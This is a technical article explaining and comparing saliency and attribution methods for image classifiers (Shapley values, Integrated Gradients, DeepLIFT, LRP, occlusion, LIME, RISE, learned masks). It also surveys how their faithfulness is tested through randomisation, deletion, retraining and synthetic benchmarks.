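Shapley values and Integrated Gradients can disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x1, x2) with the input (1, 3) and a baseline of (0, 0). Along the straight line from the baseline to the input, x1 is always the smaller value, so Integrated Gradients gives it the whole score of 1. Shapley values give each feature 0.5, because neither can raise the score alone. They call the choice between these answers "somewhat subjective", which seems right.

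Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that LIME, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, all discussed below, produce explanations of the same form, a constant plus one number for each feature that is present. They then proved that only Shapley values have all three of the following properties. The constant and the numbers add up to the score, an absent feature gets zero, and if the classifier changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever other features are present, that feature's number does not fall.

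The theorem leaves open what f(S) means for an image, since a network can't accept a picture with missing pixels. Lundberg and Lee define it as the expected score given the visible features:

f(S) = E[f(z) | z agrees with the image on S]

Lundberg and Lee call the resulting Shapley values SHAP (Shapley additive explanations). Computing this expectation exactly would require knowing how likely every possible completion of the image is, so they offer two simplifications. If the features are independent, one can fill the gaps with values from other images. If the model is also linear, one can fill them with average values, and the average image becomes SHAP's single baseline again. The uniqueness theorem holds separately for each of these definitions, so each gives its own unique set of Shapley values.

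Cost is the other difficulty. M features have 2^M subsets, so exact calculation is hopeless for the pixels of a photograph. In practice people mostly compute Shapley values for a few dozen regions. Kernel SHAP, one of Lundberg and Lee's approximations, scores a sample of subsets and fits a weighted linear regression to the results, with the weight

weight(S) = (M − 1) / [(number of subsets of size |S|) · |S| · (M − |S|)]

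With ten regions, a subset of one or nine regions has a weight of 0.1, while a subset of five has a weight of about 0.0014. Very small and very large subsets get the most weight because they show a region's effect when it is almost alone or added last. The weight is infinite for the empty and full sets, which forces the attributions to be complete.

### DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation

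Shrikumar and colleagues' DeepLIFT needs only one backward pass. It runs the network on the image and on a baseline, and records how much each unit's activation differs between the two. In the backward pass, it replaces the gradient at each ReLU with the change in the unit's output divided by the change in its input. In the two-pixel network, the input of the hidden ReLU falls from 1 at the baseline to −1 at the image, and its output falls from 1 to 0. The ratio is 0.5, although the gradient at the image is 0. Each pixel lowered the ReLU's input by 1, and the ReLU's output has weight −1 in the score, so each pixel gets (−1)·0.5·(−1) = 0.5.

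These ratios don't follow the chain rule, which makes gradients independent of how a network is implemented, so DeepLIFT violates implementation invariance. For non-negative inputs, ReLU(x1 − x2 − 1) and ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − x2) are the same function. Both output 1 at the input (3, 1), but with a zero baseline the ratio rule gives attributions of (1.5, −0.5) for the first network and (2, −1) for the second. Integrated Gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both.

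The ratio rule also gives all the credit for min(x1, x2) to the smaller input. Sundararajan and colleagues found this behaviour acceptable in their own method, but Shrikumar and colleagues considered it misleading because both inputs matter to a minimum. They added a second rule, RevealCancel, which treats positive and negative contributions separately and comes closer to Shapley values.

Layer-wise relevance propagation sets the "relevance" of the output unit to the score. Each unit then passes its relevance back to its inputs in proportion to their contributions, where an input's contribution is its activation times its weight. A unit with a relevance of 6 whose inputs contributed 2 and 1 passes back 4 and 2. As *Playing the network backward* explains, the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, except for the share that goes to the network's constants and to small numbers added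 to avoid division by zero.

Lundberg and Lee describe layer-wise relevance propagation as DeepLIFT with a reference activation of zero for every unit. At (1, 1) the hidden unit of the two-pixel network is also zero, so it contributes nothing. The whole score of 1 comes from the constant in 1 − h, and the basic rule gives both pixels a score of 0. Variants of the rule weight positive and negative contributions differently, which changes the maps, but the user must choose the weights.

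Relevance propagation was designed for layers with fixed weights, but vision transformers also have layers whose weights depend on the image. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and represents each patch by a list of numbers, called a token. In its attention layers, each token takes in a weighted average of the "values" of the other tokens. The network computes those weights by comparing "queries" with "keys" and applying a softmax. The weights and the values both depend on the image, and the output is their product. Layer normalisation causes a similar problem because it rescales each token by its own mean and variance. Both kinds of layer break the rule that relevance stays constant from layer to layer.

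CP-LRP, one of the adaptations, treats the attention weights and the normalisation statistics as constants and sends all relevance through the values, so it leaves out why one patch drew on another. AttnLRP, as *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) describes it, splits the relevance between the two factors and carries it on through the softmax to the queries and keys. In *HiLRP* (2026), a study of relevance methods for vision transformers, AttnLRP kept 0.29 of the relevance and CP-LRP kept 0.82. AttnLRP located objects better on one standard transformer, but with more than twice the conservation error. *HiLRP* adopts the CP-LRP rule and accepts the lower localisation score. That is the right choice for anyone who wants to read the relevance scores as shares of the logit, though almost a fifth of the logit is still missing.

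### Covering parts of the image

The most direct way to test whether part of an image matters is to cover it and run the classifier again. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) moved a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face sharply lowered the probability of "Pomeranian", and the most likely label became "tennis ball". In a picture of a car, the strongest feature map in the top convolutional layer responded to the writing on the car, but the classifier's decision depended most on the wheel, so a strongly active feature need not be the decisive one.

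Occlusion needs no access to the network's weights, but it requires running the network once for each position of the square, and its results depend on the square's size. Selvaraju and colleagues tried sizes from 10 by 10 to 90 by 90 pixels and thought that 35 by 35 gave the best balance between sharpness and smoothness.

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Ribeiro and colleagues proposed, covers many parts at once. It divides the image into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels, and creates random copies of the image in which some superpixels are grey. The classifier scores each copy. LIME then looks for a weighted sum g that predicts the scores from the list of visible superpixels, minimising

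sum over copies of π(copy) · (f(copy) − g(visible superpixels))²

where π is a weight that shrinks with the copy's distance from the original. To keep the explanation short, LIME uses only a limited number of superpixels, ten in one of the paper's image examples, and the weights of these are the explanation.

*Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) used the published LIME code's default settings of 50 superpixels and 1,000 copies. This is a tiny sample of the 2^50 possible copies (about a million billion), so the weights vary somewhat from run to run. Ribeiro and colleagues reported in 2016 that explaining one prediction of a large image network took about ten minutes. They also described cases that LIME can't handle. If a classifier labels every sepia photograph "retro", no superpixel is responsible. If the score is strongly nonlinear even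 close to the image, no weighted sum fits it, although users can at least detect this from the quality of the fit. The division into superpixels also matters. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) examines it for scanned documents and notes that even the number of superpixels depends on the algorithm.

*RISE* (2018) does without superpixels. It darkens the image with thousands of random masks and averages the masks, weighting each by the classifier's score for the image behind it:

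importance of pixel i = [sum over masks of f(masked image) · M(i)] / [N · average of M(i)]

M(i) is 1 if the mask leaves pixel i visible and 0 if it hides it, and N is the number of masks. According to *Explaining by Removing* (2020), which places many such methods in one framework, pixel i's importance is the average score when the pixel is visible. The method makes each mask on a coarse grid and enlarges it smoothly, since hiding scattered single pixels would hardly remove an object.

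RISE is still used, mainly where the computation it needs is acceptable. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) runs it with 4,000 masks on an 8 by 8 grid as a control for methods that use the network's internals. If such a method is no more faithful than RISE, using the internals has not helped. For the very large images of pathology slides, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) warns that RISE takes a lot of computation and describes a variant for vision transformers that drops tokens instead of masking pixels.

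### Learned masks

Random masks are wasteful if an optimiser can look for the best one. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, give every pixel a mask value m between 0 and 1 and mix the photograph with something uninformative. With a constant colour μ, the masked image is

Φ(pixel) = m·(original value) + (1 − m)·μ

They also tried random noise in place of μ, and a blur that gets stronger as m approaches 0. Gradient descent then adjusts the mask to lower the class score as much as possible while hiding as little of the image as possible. The hidden area is the saliency map.

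Fong and Vedaldi distinguish this objective, deletion, from preservation, which looks for the smallest area that keeps the score high when everything else is removed. With either objective, a finely detailed mask can create an adversarial example, an image changed in ways people barely see that still changes the network's decision. A deletion mask can then lower the score without hiding anything important. Fong and Vedaldi reduced the problem by optimising a coarse mask, enlarging it, and penalising abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, found more such artefacts with deletion than with preservation. They suspect that deletion is too easy, because any pattern that raises the score of one of the other 999 ImageNet classes will lower the score of the class in question.

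### Why two pixels get so many different scores

With a black baseline, the image (1, 1) has only four masked versions. The two-pixel classifier scores 1 when either or both pixels are visible and 0 when neither is. These scores are enough to work out all of the methods by hand, except that the gradient and Integrated Gradients also use images between these four.

| Method | What it compares | Pixel 1, pixel 2 |
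|---|---|---|
| Gradient | the image and tiny changes to it | 0, 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | all brightness levels from black to the image | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Shapley values | arrival of the pixel, averaged over both orders | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Occlusion, one pixel at a time | the image and the image without that pixel | 0, 0 |
| Occlusion, both pixels together | the image and the black image | 1 for the pair |
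| LIME, all four masks weighted equally | best linear fit | 0.5, 0.5 |
| LIME, weights 1, ½, ½ and ¼ | best linear fit, favouring masks near the image | 0.33, 0.33 |
| RISE, all four masks equally likely | average score with the pixel visible | 1, 1 |
| Learned mask, deletion | smallest area whose removal lowers the score | 1, 1 |
| Learned mask, preservation | smallest area that keeps the score | 1, 0 or 0, 1 |

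All of these results are calculated correctly. Occlusion measures the effect of hiding one pixel, which leaves the score at 1 because the other pixel is enough. Hiding both lowers the score to 0. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values divide that drop equally between the pixels, which is the only fair division because the pixels are interchangeable. Deletion has to hide both pixels to have any effect, while preservation can keep either one, with no basis for choosing between them.

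The agreement between LIME and Shapley values is partly a coincidence. The unweighted fit also has a constant of 0.25, so it predicts 0.25 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.25 for the full image, which scores 1. Giving more weight to the masks near the image brings LIME closer to occlusion, and the result approaches (0, 0) as the weighting narrows. Users who keep the default width make this choice without noticing. With RISE, only the differences between pixel scores are meaningful, because a third pixel that the classifier ignored would still score 0.75, the average over the four masks.

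People make mistakes when they take the answer to one question for the answer to another. An occlusion map that is blank over a cat's eyes does not show that the eyes are unimportant, since the classifier may need only one of them. Shrikumar and colleagues raised this objection to all methods that perturb one input at a time. Nor does an attribution of 0.5 mean that removing the pixel would lower the score by 0.5. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a much more general result of this kind about complete methods, which a later section explains. With two pixels, one can report the score for all four combinations of masked and unmasked pixels. With 50 superpixels there are too many combinations to report, but masking a few of them by hand takes little effort and is often worthwhile.

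### What stands for absence

So far we have used black to represent "nothing there", but a different baseline can change the attributions, even their sign. For example, the image (0.3, 0.4) scores 0.7. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives 0.3 and 0.4. With a mid-grey baseline of (0.5, 0.5), which scores 1, it gives −0.2 and −0.1, so both pixels now count as evidence against the class. Both results are correct, because the pixels are brighter than black but darker than mid-grey.

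*Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) separates the formula for Integrated Gradients into two factors, the distance from the baseline and the accumulated gradients. If the distance is zero, the attribution is zero, whatever the gradients are. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients therefore gives black pixels zero attribution, as gradient times input does.

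Sundararajan and colleagues recommended a baseline that scores near zero and contains no signal. A low score alone isn't enough, because an adversarial example made from a picture of a microscope may score zero for "elephant", and the attributions would then reflect the microscope. They considered a black image suitable for object recognition and also accepted random noise, though black gave cleaner edges.

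More recent measurements suggest that black is a poor default. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) compared three baselines on 500 ImageNet images, using a score based on adding and removing pixels in order of importance (higher is better). Ordinary Integrated Gradients scored 0.156 with black, 0.272 with the average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the image. The paper's own method, which replaces the straight line with a path from coarse to fine detail, varied less, from 0.314 to 0.345. The ranking of the methods also depended on the baseline, since a rival called GIG scored slightly higher than the paper's method with the average colour.

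*FRInGe* (2026) reviews attempts to avoid depending on one baseline. Expected Gradients, for example, averages Integrated Gradients over many baselines drawn from the training data. Averaging the attributions from the black and grey baselines above would give (0.05, 0.15), which sums to the image's score minus the average baseline score of 0.5. This makes the result less sensitive to any single baseline, but it explains how the image differs from a mixture of baselines, which somebody still has to choose.

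Masking raises the same problem more visibly. A grey square on a photograph is itself an object with four sharp edges, and a blurred patch keeps the colours of what it covers. *Fidelity of Interpretability Methods and Perturbation Artifacts in Neural Networks* (2022) reports that a slight blur adds hardly any artefacts but also removes hardly any information. A stronger blur removes more but is more likely to add artefacts, until the image is close to one flat colour.

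Photographs with grey holes are also unlike the training data. If the score falls, the mask may have removed evidence the classifier used, or the classifier may just be responding unpredictably to an unfamiliar kind of image. Shapley values have the same problem because they require scores for mixtures of the image and the baseline. Integrated Gradients avoids these patchworks by following a straight line from the baseline to the image, but the photographs along that line are unnaturally dim.

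### Filling the hole with a generative model

Chang and colleagues proposed to replace the covered region with something that could plausibly have been there. Their formula for the score with a region r hidden averages over possible contents of the region:

p(class | rest of image) = average of p(class | rest of image, contents of r), with the contents drawn from a generative model that sees the rest

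This defines absence the same way as Lundberg and Lee's conditional expectation, but uses a neural network to approximate the likely completions. The generative model was a GAN (generative adversarial network) that had learned to fill holes in photographs with matching texture. A GAN trains a generator against a second network that tries to tell the generator's images from real ones.

The FIDO method learns a probability for each pixel instead of a mask. At every step, it draws a batch of masks from these probabilities, fills in the masked areas, scores the results and adjusts the probabilities. The preservation version looks for the smallest area that keeps the class score high when the generator fills in the rest. Processing one image took about a minute on a graphics processor.

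When Chang and colleagues hid random pixels in 1,000 photographs, the classifier gave the correct class a higher probability after generative filling than after filling with the average colour, a blur or noise. Generative filling also produced maps with fewer stray patches outside the object. The saliency metric is lower, and therefore better, when a map's bounding box is small and the classifier still recognises its contents after they are cropped and enlarged. On this metric, FIDO scored −0.021 with the GAN, 0.766 with blurring and 0.836 with the average colour. In a photograph of a tench, a fish, the map highlighted the net around it, and Chang and colleagues suggest that the classifier used this context.

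Other results were less favourable. When Chang and colleagues used the maps to draw boxes around objects, the error was 57.0% with the GAN, against 46.7% with a simple local average and 41.9% for Grad-CAM. They argue, fairly, that a map of the few pixels a classifier needs shouldn't be expected to fill a human-drawn box. A more serious concern is that their test of removing pixels in order of importance used the same GAN to fill the gaps, which may favour maps made with it. They acknowledge this, and point out that FIDO with other generative fillers also beat the simple fills on that test.

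*Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability* (Phang, Park and Geras, 2020) tested infilling, which replaces the masked pixels, in a network trained to produce masks. For a fixed classifier, the localisation error was 36.1% without infilling, 36.2% with blurring, and 39.4% and 39.6% with two generative fillers. Phang, Park and Geras got their best maps, with an error of 33.2%, by continuing to train the classifier on masked images and keeping a pool of its earlier versions. But they point out that such a map shows what could be salient to any classifier, so it may not explain a particular one.

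Generative filling makes masked images look natural only to the extent that the generator is good, a limit that Chang and colleagues acknowledge. Even a perfect generator can hide a pixel's importance. Suppose that images have two pixels, which are always equal in the training data, and that a classifier's score is the value of pixel 1. For the image (1, 1), a black patch over pixel 1 lowers the score from 1 to 0, showing that the classifier depends on it. A perfect generator would fill the hole with 1 to match pixel 2, leaving the score unchanged, so the only pixel the classifier uses would seem unimportant. Similarly, in a real photograph, a generator might restore a watermark that always accompanies a certain kind of picture. A crude patch may therefore be better for finding spurious cues, even though the masked image looks odd.

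*On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) applies the idea of plausible absence to Integrated Gradients baselines for medical images. It argues for a counterfactual baseline, a realistic version of the same scan without the disease, because a black or noisy image may score near zero for the disease without being a possible scan of anybody. By completeness, the attributions then add up to the difference in score between the patient's scan and this healthy version. But if the generator that produces the healthy version also changes something unrelated to the disease, those pixels can receive credit too.

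## Whether a saliency map reflects the classifier

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, call a saliency map faithful if it gives high scores to pixels whose removal would greatly reduce the classifier's confidence and low scores to pixels whose removal would hardly change it.

Satisfying axioms such as those behind Integrated Gradients does not establish that a map is faithful. Tomsett and colleagues point out that a method could give every pixel the same score and still satisfy several of these axioms, including implementation invariance and the requirement that scores add up to the output. Since nobody knows which pixels a large network uses, researchers have had to devise indirect tests of faithfulness, and most of these tests have turned out to need validation too.

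### Maps of a network with random weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reasoned that a map that explains a particular network should change when the network is replaced. They replaced a trained classifier's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the top down, and redrew the map at each step until nothing the network had learned was left. This took 17 steps for Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier. They compared each new map with the original by eye and with several similarity measures, including Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps rank the pixels identically and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

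In their other test, they shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a 0 might be labelled 7, and trained the same kind of network until it gave the shuffled label for more than 95% of the training images. It could do this only by memorising them, and it did no better than guessing on new images. A method that gives much the same map for this network as for a properly trained one cannot be explaining how the images relate to their labels.

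Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests, but Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Their maps did not change on any of the networks and datasets, however many layers had random weights. When the labels were shuffled, the Guided Backpropagation maps changed visibly but still gave positive scores to most of the digit, so a person could easily have mistaken one for a sensible explanation.

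Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, which marks abrupt changes in brightness. An edge detector uses no classifier or training data, yet its output looked strikingly similar to some saliency maps, especially those from Guided Backpropagation and its variants. The researchers suggest that convolution itself may cause the similarity. For example, a network might have a single 3 by 3 filter, a ReLU at every position and a sum over all positions. Where the image is uniform, neighbouring ReLUs are all on or all off, so the gradient is the same throughout that region. At an edge, the pattern of active ReLUs changes, which changes the gradient. The edge therefore appears in the map even if the filter's weights are random.

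The results for Integrated Gradients and gradient times input were mixed. The bird in one photograph was still recognisable in their maps after several blocks of the network had been randomised, and the rank correlation with the original map stayed high if one ignored the signs of the attributions. With the signs included, it fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. A made-up example with four pixels shows how both can happen:

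| Pixel value | Trained gradient | Gradient × input | Random gradient | Gradient × input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.2 | −1 | −0.1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | −2 | −1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

If we ignore signs, both maps rank the pixels from darkest to brightest, so their rank correlation is 1, but with signs it is 0.2. The pixel values vary more than the gradients, so they determine what the map looks like. The effect is strongest for images that are mostly black, such as handwritten digits.

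Sundararajan and Taly replied that the sign is part of the attribution and that Integrated Gradients passes the randomization test when the sign is kept. They are right about the method, but many people draw these maps in shades of a single colour, which discards the sign, so they largely see the photograph.

### Objections to the randomisation tests

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images confounds the comparison. In a picture of a handwritten digit, the digit is the only thing there. A random network may respond to its strokes, and a trained network uses them, so both maps should show the digit, whatever the method. ImageNet photographs, which usually have one object in the middle, may have the same problem. Yona and Greenfeld would instead average the difference between the maps over several tasks that the same image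 could belong to:

effect of the network on the map of x = sum over tasks t of [map(x; network trained on t) − map(x; random network)] · P(t | x)

Adebayo and colleagues included only the natural task in this sum.

Yona and Greenfeld tested saliency maps on tasks that require a trained network to look at something in particular. In one, they deleted the bottom half of the digit in half the images and trained a network to recognise which images were incomplete. Guided Backpropagation then gave clearly different maps for the trained network and a random one, even on an intact digit. In another, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, and trained one network to name the shape and a second to name the digit. Both reached 99% accuracy, and the maps highlighted the shape for the first network and the digit for the second. They also paired small ImageNet pictures, such as an espresso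 and a baboon, and always took the label from the same group of five classes. A ResNet-18 trained on these pairs reached about 77% accuracy, and its maps highlighted only the espresso, whereas the maps of a random network highlighted both pictures. In all these experiments, Guided Backpropagation did as well as the plain gradient.

This shows that Guided Backpropagation can depend on the network's weights. I think it gives less support for using the method in practice, because people mostly want explanations of ordinary photographs, and for those the maps look the same whether the network is trained or has random weights.

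Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using the randomisation test to rank methods. On 1,000 ImageNet images, they replaced the 30 highest-scoring patches of each map with blurred copies and measured how far the classifier's score fell. Guided Backpropagation and several variants of layer-wise relevance propagation did substantially better than the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. The randomisation test ranks these methods in nearly the opposite order.

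Part of their explanation is noise. Adebayo and colleagues had also compared maps with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which contains the factor

(2·σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance between corresponding patches of the two maps, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If a map is random noise, its covariance with any other map is about zero, so the index is close to zero too, which counts as a perfect result. A method that ignored the network and drew random dots would pass with top marks. Gradients of deep ReLU networks are themselves noisy, so some of their success in the test may have the same cause.

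Randomising a network's top layers leaves much of its behaviour in place, so a faithful saliency map should also stay much the same. If the lower layers do not respond to a lake's smooth surface, the layers above cannot respond to it either, and a faithful map should leave the lake blank before and after randomisation. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose two equally large groups of units feed into a unit with random weights, and every activation in one group is at least ten times as large as any in the other. By Binder and colleagues' theorem, the probability that the weaker group contributes more is at most about 3%. In ResNets, skip connections also carry signals past the randomised layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of a ResNet-34, the logits before and after were clearly correlated.

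Some of these researchers helped devise layer-wise relevance propagation, which does poorly in the randomisation test, and the occlusion test they prefer has its own weaknesses. The argument about noise doesn't depend on either point. They accept that a map should respond to the network's weights, and recommend using the randomisation test only as a yes-or-no check.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the Model Parameter Randomisation Test (MPRT). Their Smooth MPRT averages over noisy samples to reduce the influence of noise. Their Efficient MPRT measures how much more complex the map becomes once all the weights are random, without using similarity measures.

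Failing the test is more informative than passing it, because even noise passes. But a failure applies only to the kind of image and network tested, where it means the map cannot show whether the network has learned anything. That is reason enough not to use Guided Backpropagation to debug a photograph classifier.

Developers of new methods still report the test of randomizing a network's weights. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) shows that its maps correlate less with the originals as more layers are randomized. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025), whose method explains the distance between two images in a network's internal representation, found correlations between −0.10 and 0.28 when it shuffled weights from the top down, but 0.92 when it shuffled only the fourth of the listed layers. The high correlation could mean that the method is insensitive to that layer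 or that the layer matters little to the network, and the test cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### Deletion and insertion scores

Randomisation tests change the network and keep the image, while deletion tests keep the network and change the image. Deletion tests remove the pixels that a map ranks highest, a few at a time, and track the classifier's score, which should fall quickly if the map is faithful. Removing the lowest-ranked pixels first should make the score fall slowly. Insertion tests start from a blank or blurred picture and restore the highest-ranked pixels first.

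To get a single number from a deletion test, researchers often use the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC):

AOPC = 1/(L + 1) · sum over k = 1 … L of [f(x) − f(x with the first k pixels removed)]

averaged over all images, where f is the probability of the predicted class and L the number of removals. If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 in three steps, the AOPC is (0.4 + 0.7 + 0.8)/4 = 0.475. Another score, simply called faithfulness, changes one pixel at a time and calculates the correlation between each pixel's attribution and the resulting drop. This is a poor fit for a saturated classifier. In the two-pixel example, removing either pixel from the image (1, 1) leaves the score at 1, so there are no drops for the attributions to correlate with.

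Tomsett and colleagues used methods from psychological testing to check whether such scores are consistent. They trained a network to 86% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and scored four saliency methods on all 10,000 test images: the size of the gradient, gradient times input, a version of SHAP, and deep Taylor decomposition, which is related to layer-wise relevance propagation. They also included an edge detector for comparison, and removed up to 100 of each image's 1,024 pixels.

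The results depended on how they removed a pixel. When they replaced it with the average colour, gradient times input came first, and when they used a random colour, SHAP did. The order of removal mattered even more. Removing the lowest-ranked pixels first reversed the ranking of the methods, so that the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition came out best. An edge detector doesn't use the classifier at all, so a test that ranks it among the best cannot be measuring only faithfulness.

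Tomsett and colleagues attribute the edge detector's success to the images. It gives its lowest scores to large areas of even colour, and replacing these with another even colour removes little information. Replacing the pixels along an edge changes the contrast but leaves the edge in place, so removing the highest-ranked pixels does less damage than it should.

The scores also rank the methods differently from one image to the next. Krippendorff's alpha measures how consistent these rankings are across images, with 1 for identical rankings and 0 for chance agreement. Values below 0.65 are often considered unreliable, and Tomsett and colleagues found none above 0.48, or 0.37 without the edge detector. A method's average score over 10,000 images can therefore be very precise but still a poor guide to which map to trust for the next image. The scores also don't seem to measure the same thing.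 The correlation between faithfulness and AOPC with the highest-ranked pixels removed first ranged from 0.00 to 0.34, depending on the method.

These results come from one network and one dataset, and Tomsett and colleagues present them as proof that the scores can be unreliable, not that they always are. Later work suggests that the problem also affects larger images. The 2026 comparison of baselines for Integrated Gradients described in the previous section also found that the ranking of methods depended on how missing pixels were filled in.

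Scores that use bounding boxes have a similar weakness. Phang and colleagues compared their masks with a fixed mask that keeps the central half of every picture. On the saliency metric, which rewards small boxes whose contents the classifier still recognises, the fixed mask scored −0.09, better than any learned mask in the same set of experiments (lower is better). Photographers usually put the subject in the middle, so a map can do well on this metric without reflecting any classifier.

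### Removing pixels and retraining

A deletion test gives the network images unlike its training data, so the score may fall for that reason alone, even if the deleted pixels were unimportant. Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR (remove and retrain) in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) to address this problem. ROAR computes a map for every image, replaces the highest-ranked share of pixels with an uninformative value, and trains a new network of the same design on the modified images. If the maps identified the important pixels, the new network should be much less accurate than the original, and less accurate than one trained after the same number of pixels were removed at random.

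Hooker and colleagues found that many popular methods did no better than removing pixels at random on several large image datasets. The exceptions were two variants of SmoothGrad, one that squares the noisy gradients before averaging them and one that takes their variance. DiffROAR, Shah and colleagues' later version of the test, gave similarly discouraging results for the plain gradient on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet.

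Retraining creates a different difficulty, since the new network need not use what the old one used. The Fisher vector classifier recognised horses by a source tag, so a perfectly faithful map would highlight the tag. With the tags removed, a newly trained classifier would learn to recognise the horses themselves, and its accuracy might hardly fall, so ROAR would rate the map as poor. If the removed area is always horse-shaped, the new network can also learn the class from the shape of the hole.

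ROAR is thus better at showing where a dataset holds information about the labels than at showing what one trained classifier relies on. Tomsett and colleagues left it out of their study because it requires training a network from scratch for every method and every share of pixels removed, and because it rates methods only as a whole, so it cannot help decide whether to trust a particular map.

### Images with a known answer

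Researchers who build the images themselves can arrange for only one part to determine the label, then check whether the map highlights it. Yona and Greenfeld's tasks work this way, and so does Shah and colleagues' BlockMNIST, which puts a digit next to an uninformative pattern.

Plain gradient maps picked out the relevant object in Yona and Greenfeld's experiment, but on BlockMNIST they highlighted both the digit and the pattern. The difference in tasks may explain this. It may also matter that Yona and Greenfeld showed example maps for readers to judge by eye. In either case, a method's success on one artificial task does not guarantee success on another.

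The part of an image that determines the label may also differ from the part the network uses. BlockMNIST comes close to showing both, because Shah and colleagues checked that the networks relied on the digit. With the espresso and baboon pairs, the network was wrong on almost a quarter of the images, and on those it may well have relied on the wrong picture.

The larger problem is that results on artificial images may not carry over to real ones. Tomsett and colleagues generated images by fixed rules so that the correct answers would be known, but this forced them to use very simple models, and the results did not resemble those for more complex networks. Chaszczewicz (2023) reviews this literature in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* and concludes that neither scores nor artificial datasets can currently show that a saliency method is reliable in general. Tests on artificial images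 are still the clearest way to catch a method's mistakes, and a method that highlights an irrelevant pattern in them is suspect on other images too.

### Cues that spread inside the network

A saliency map scores each location, which suggests that the evidence stays where it is in the image. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, tested how long this remains true inside a network. They used Waterbirds, a dataset in which the background, land or water, usually matches the type of bird, and UrbanCars, where the scene and a second object are spurious cues. For each image, they made a copy without the cue and kept the pair only if removing the cue lowered the predicted class's logit by more than a set amount.

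They then ran both images through the network and, at one layer at a time, replaced the activations at the cue's location with those from the copy. The rest of the network continued from there. Their measure of the effect is

W = (logit with the cue − logit after the replacement) / (logit with the cue − logit of the copy)

Suppose the logit is 6 with the water background and 4 without it. If replacing the activations at an early layer lowers the logit to 4.2, then W = 1.8/2 = 0.9, and nearly all of the cue's influence is still at its original location. If the same replacement at a later layer lowers the logit only to 5.8, then W = 0.1, and most of the influence is now elsewhere.

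In 86.2% to 93.1% of the pairs, depending on the dataset and network, W fell to a low value and stayed there for several layers, a pattern Wang and Lu call evidence lock-in. The median starting point of lock-in was 57% to 66% of the way through the network. In most pairs, the difference between the two images began to spread to other locations before W fell.

The paper's subtitle, which says that classifiers keep using cues after they are removed, applies only to cues the classifier has already received. By construction, W is 1 when the replacement is made in the image itself, so the finding does not affect deletion tests on the image. Some lock-in is unavoidable because many vision transformers compute their answer from one extra token, and replacing the image patches after the last layer cannot change it. The lock-in reported here is informative because it starts so early.

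This matters most for methods such as Grad-CAM, which assume that each cell in a late layer's feature maps represents the image patch at the same position. If the influence of a water background has moved to the cells over the bird by that layer, Grad-CAM could highlight the bird even though the classifier relies on the water. This inference is plausible but still needs a test, because Wang and Lu's main experiments do not include saliency maps.

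### Different maps for the same prediction

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues, in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods* (2017), changed how a network receives its images without changing its decisions. The two-pixel classifier makes this easy to see. It computes 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2). Suppose that someone stores every pixel value with 1 added, so that black is 1 and white is 2, and adjusts the constant to match:

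1 − ReLU(3 − x1 − x2)

The image (0.3, 0.4) becomes (1.3, 1.4), and both classifiers give it a score of 0.7. They agree on every other image too, and both have a gradient of (1, 1). But gradient times input changes from (0.3, 0.4) to (1.3, 1.4), even though the picture and the decision are the same.

Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero makes the same jump, because zero no longer stands for black. Moving the baseline to the new black, (1, 1), restores the values 0.3 and 0.4. The shift is a good test of whether a method depends on an arbitrary convention, and it gives users a reason to choose a meaningful image as the baseline rather than whatever the software stores as zero.

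Other researchers left the network alone and altered the image. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, in *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile* (2017), found changes that people can barely see and that leave the predicted label as it was, but that move the highlighted region elsewhere. Dombrowski and colleagues (2019) went further and chose the map they wanted in advance. They searched for an altered image x' that minimises

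‖map(x') − target map‖² + γ·‖output(x') − output(x)‖²

where γ sets how strictly the network's output must stay the same. In one example, the map of a dog photograph spelled out a message that the explanation had been manipulated.

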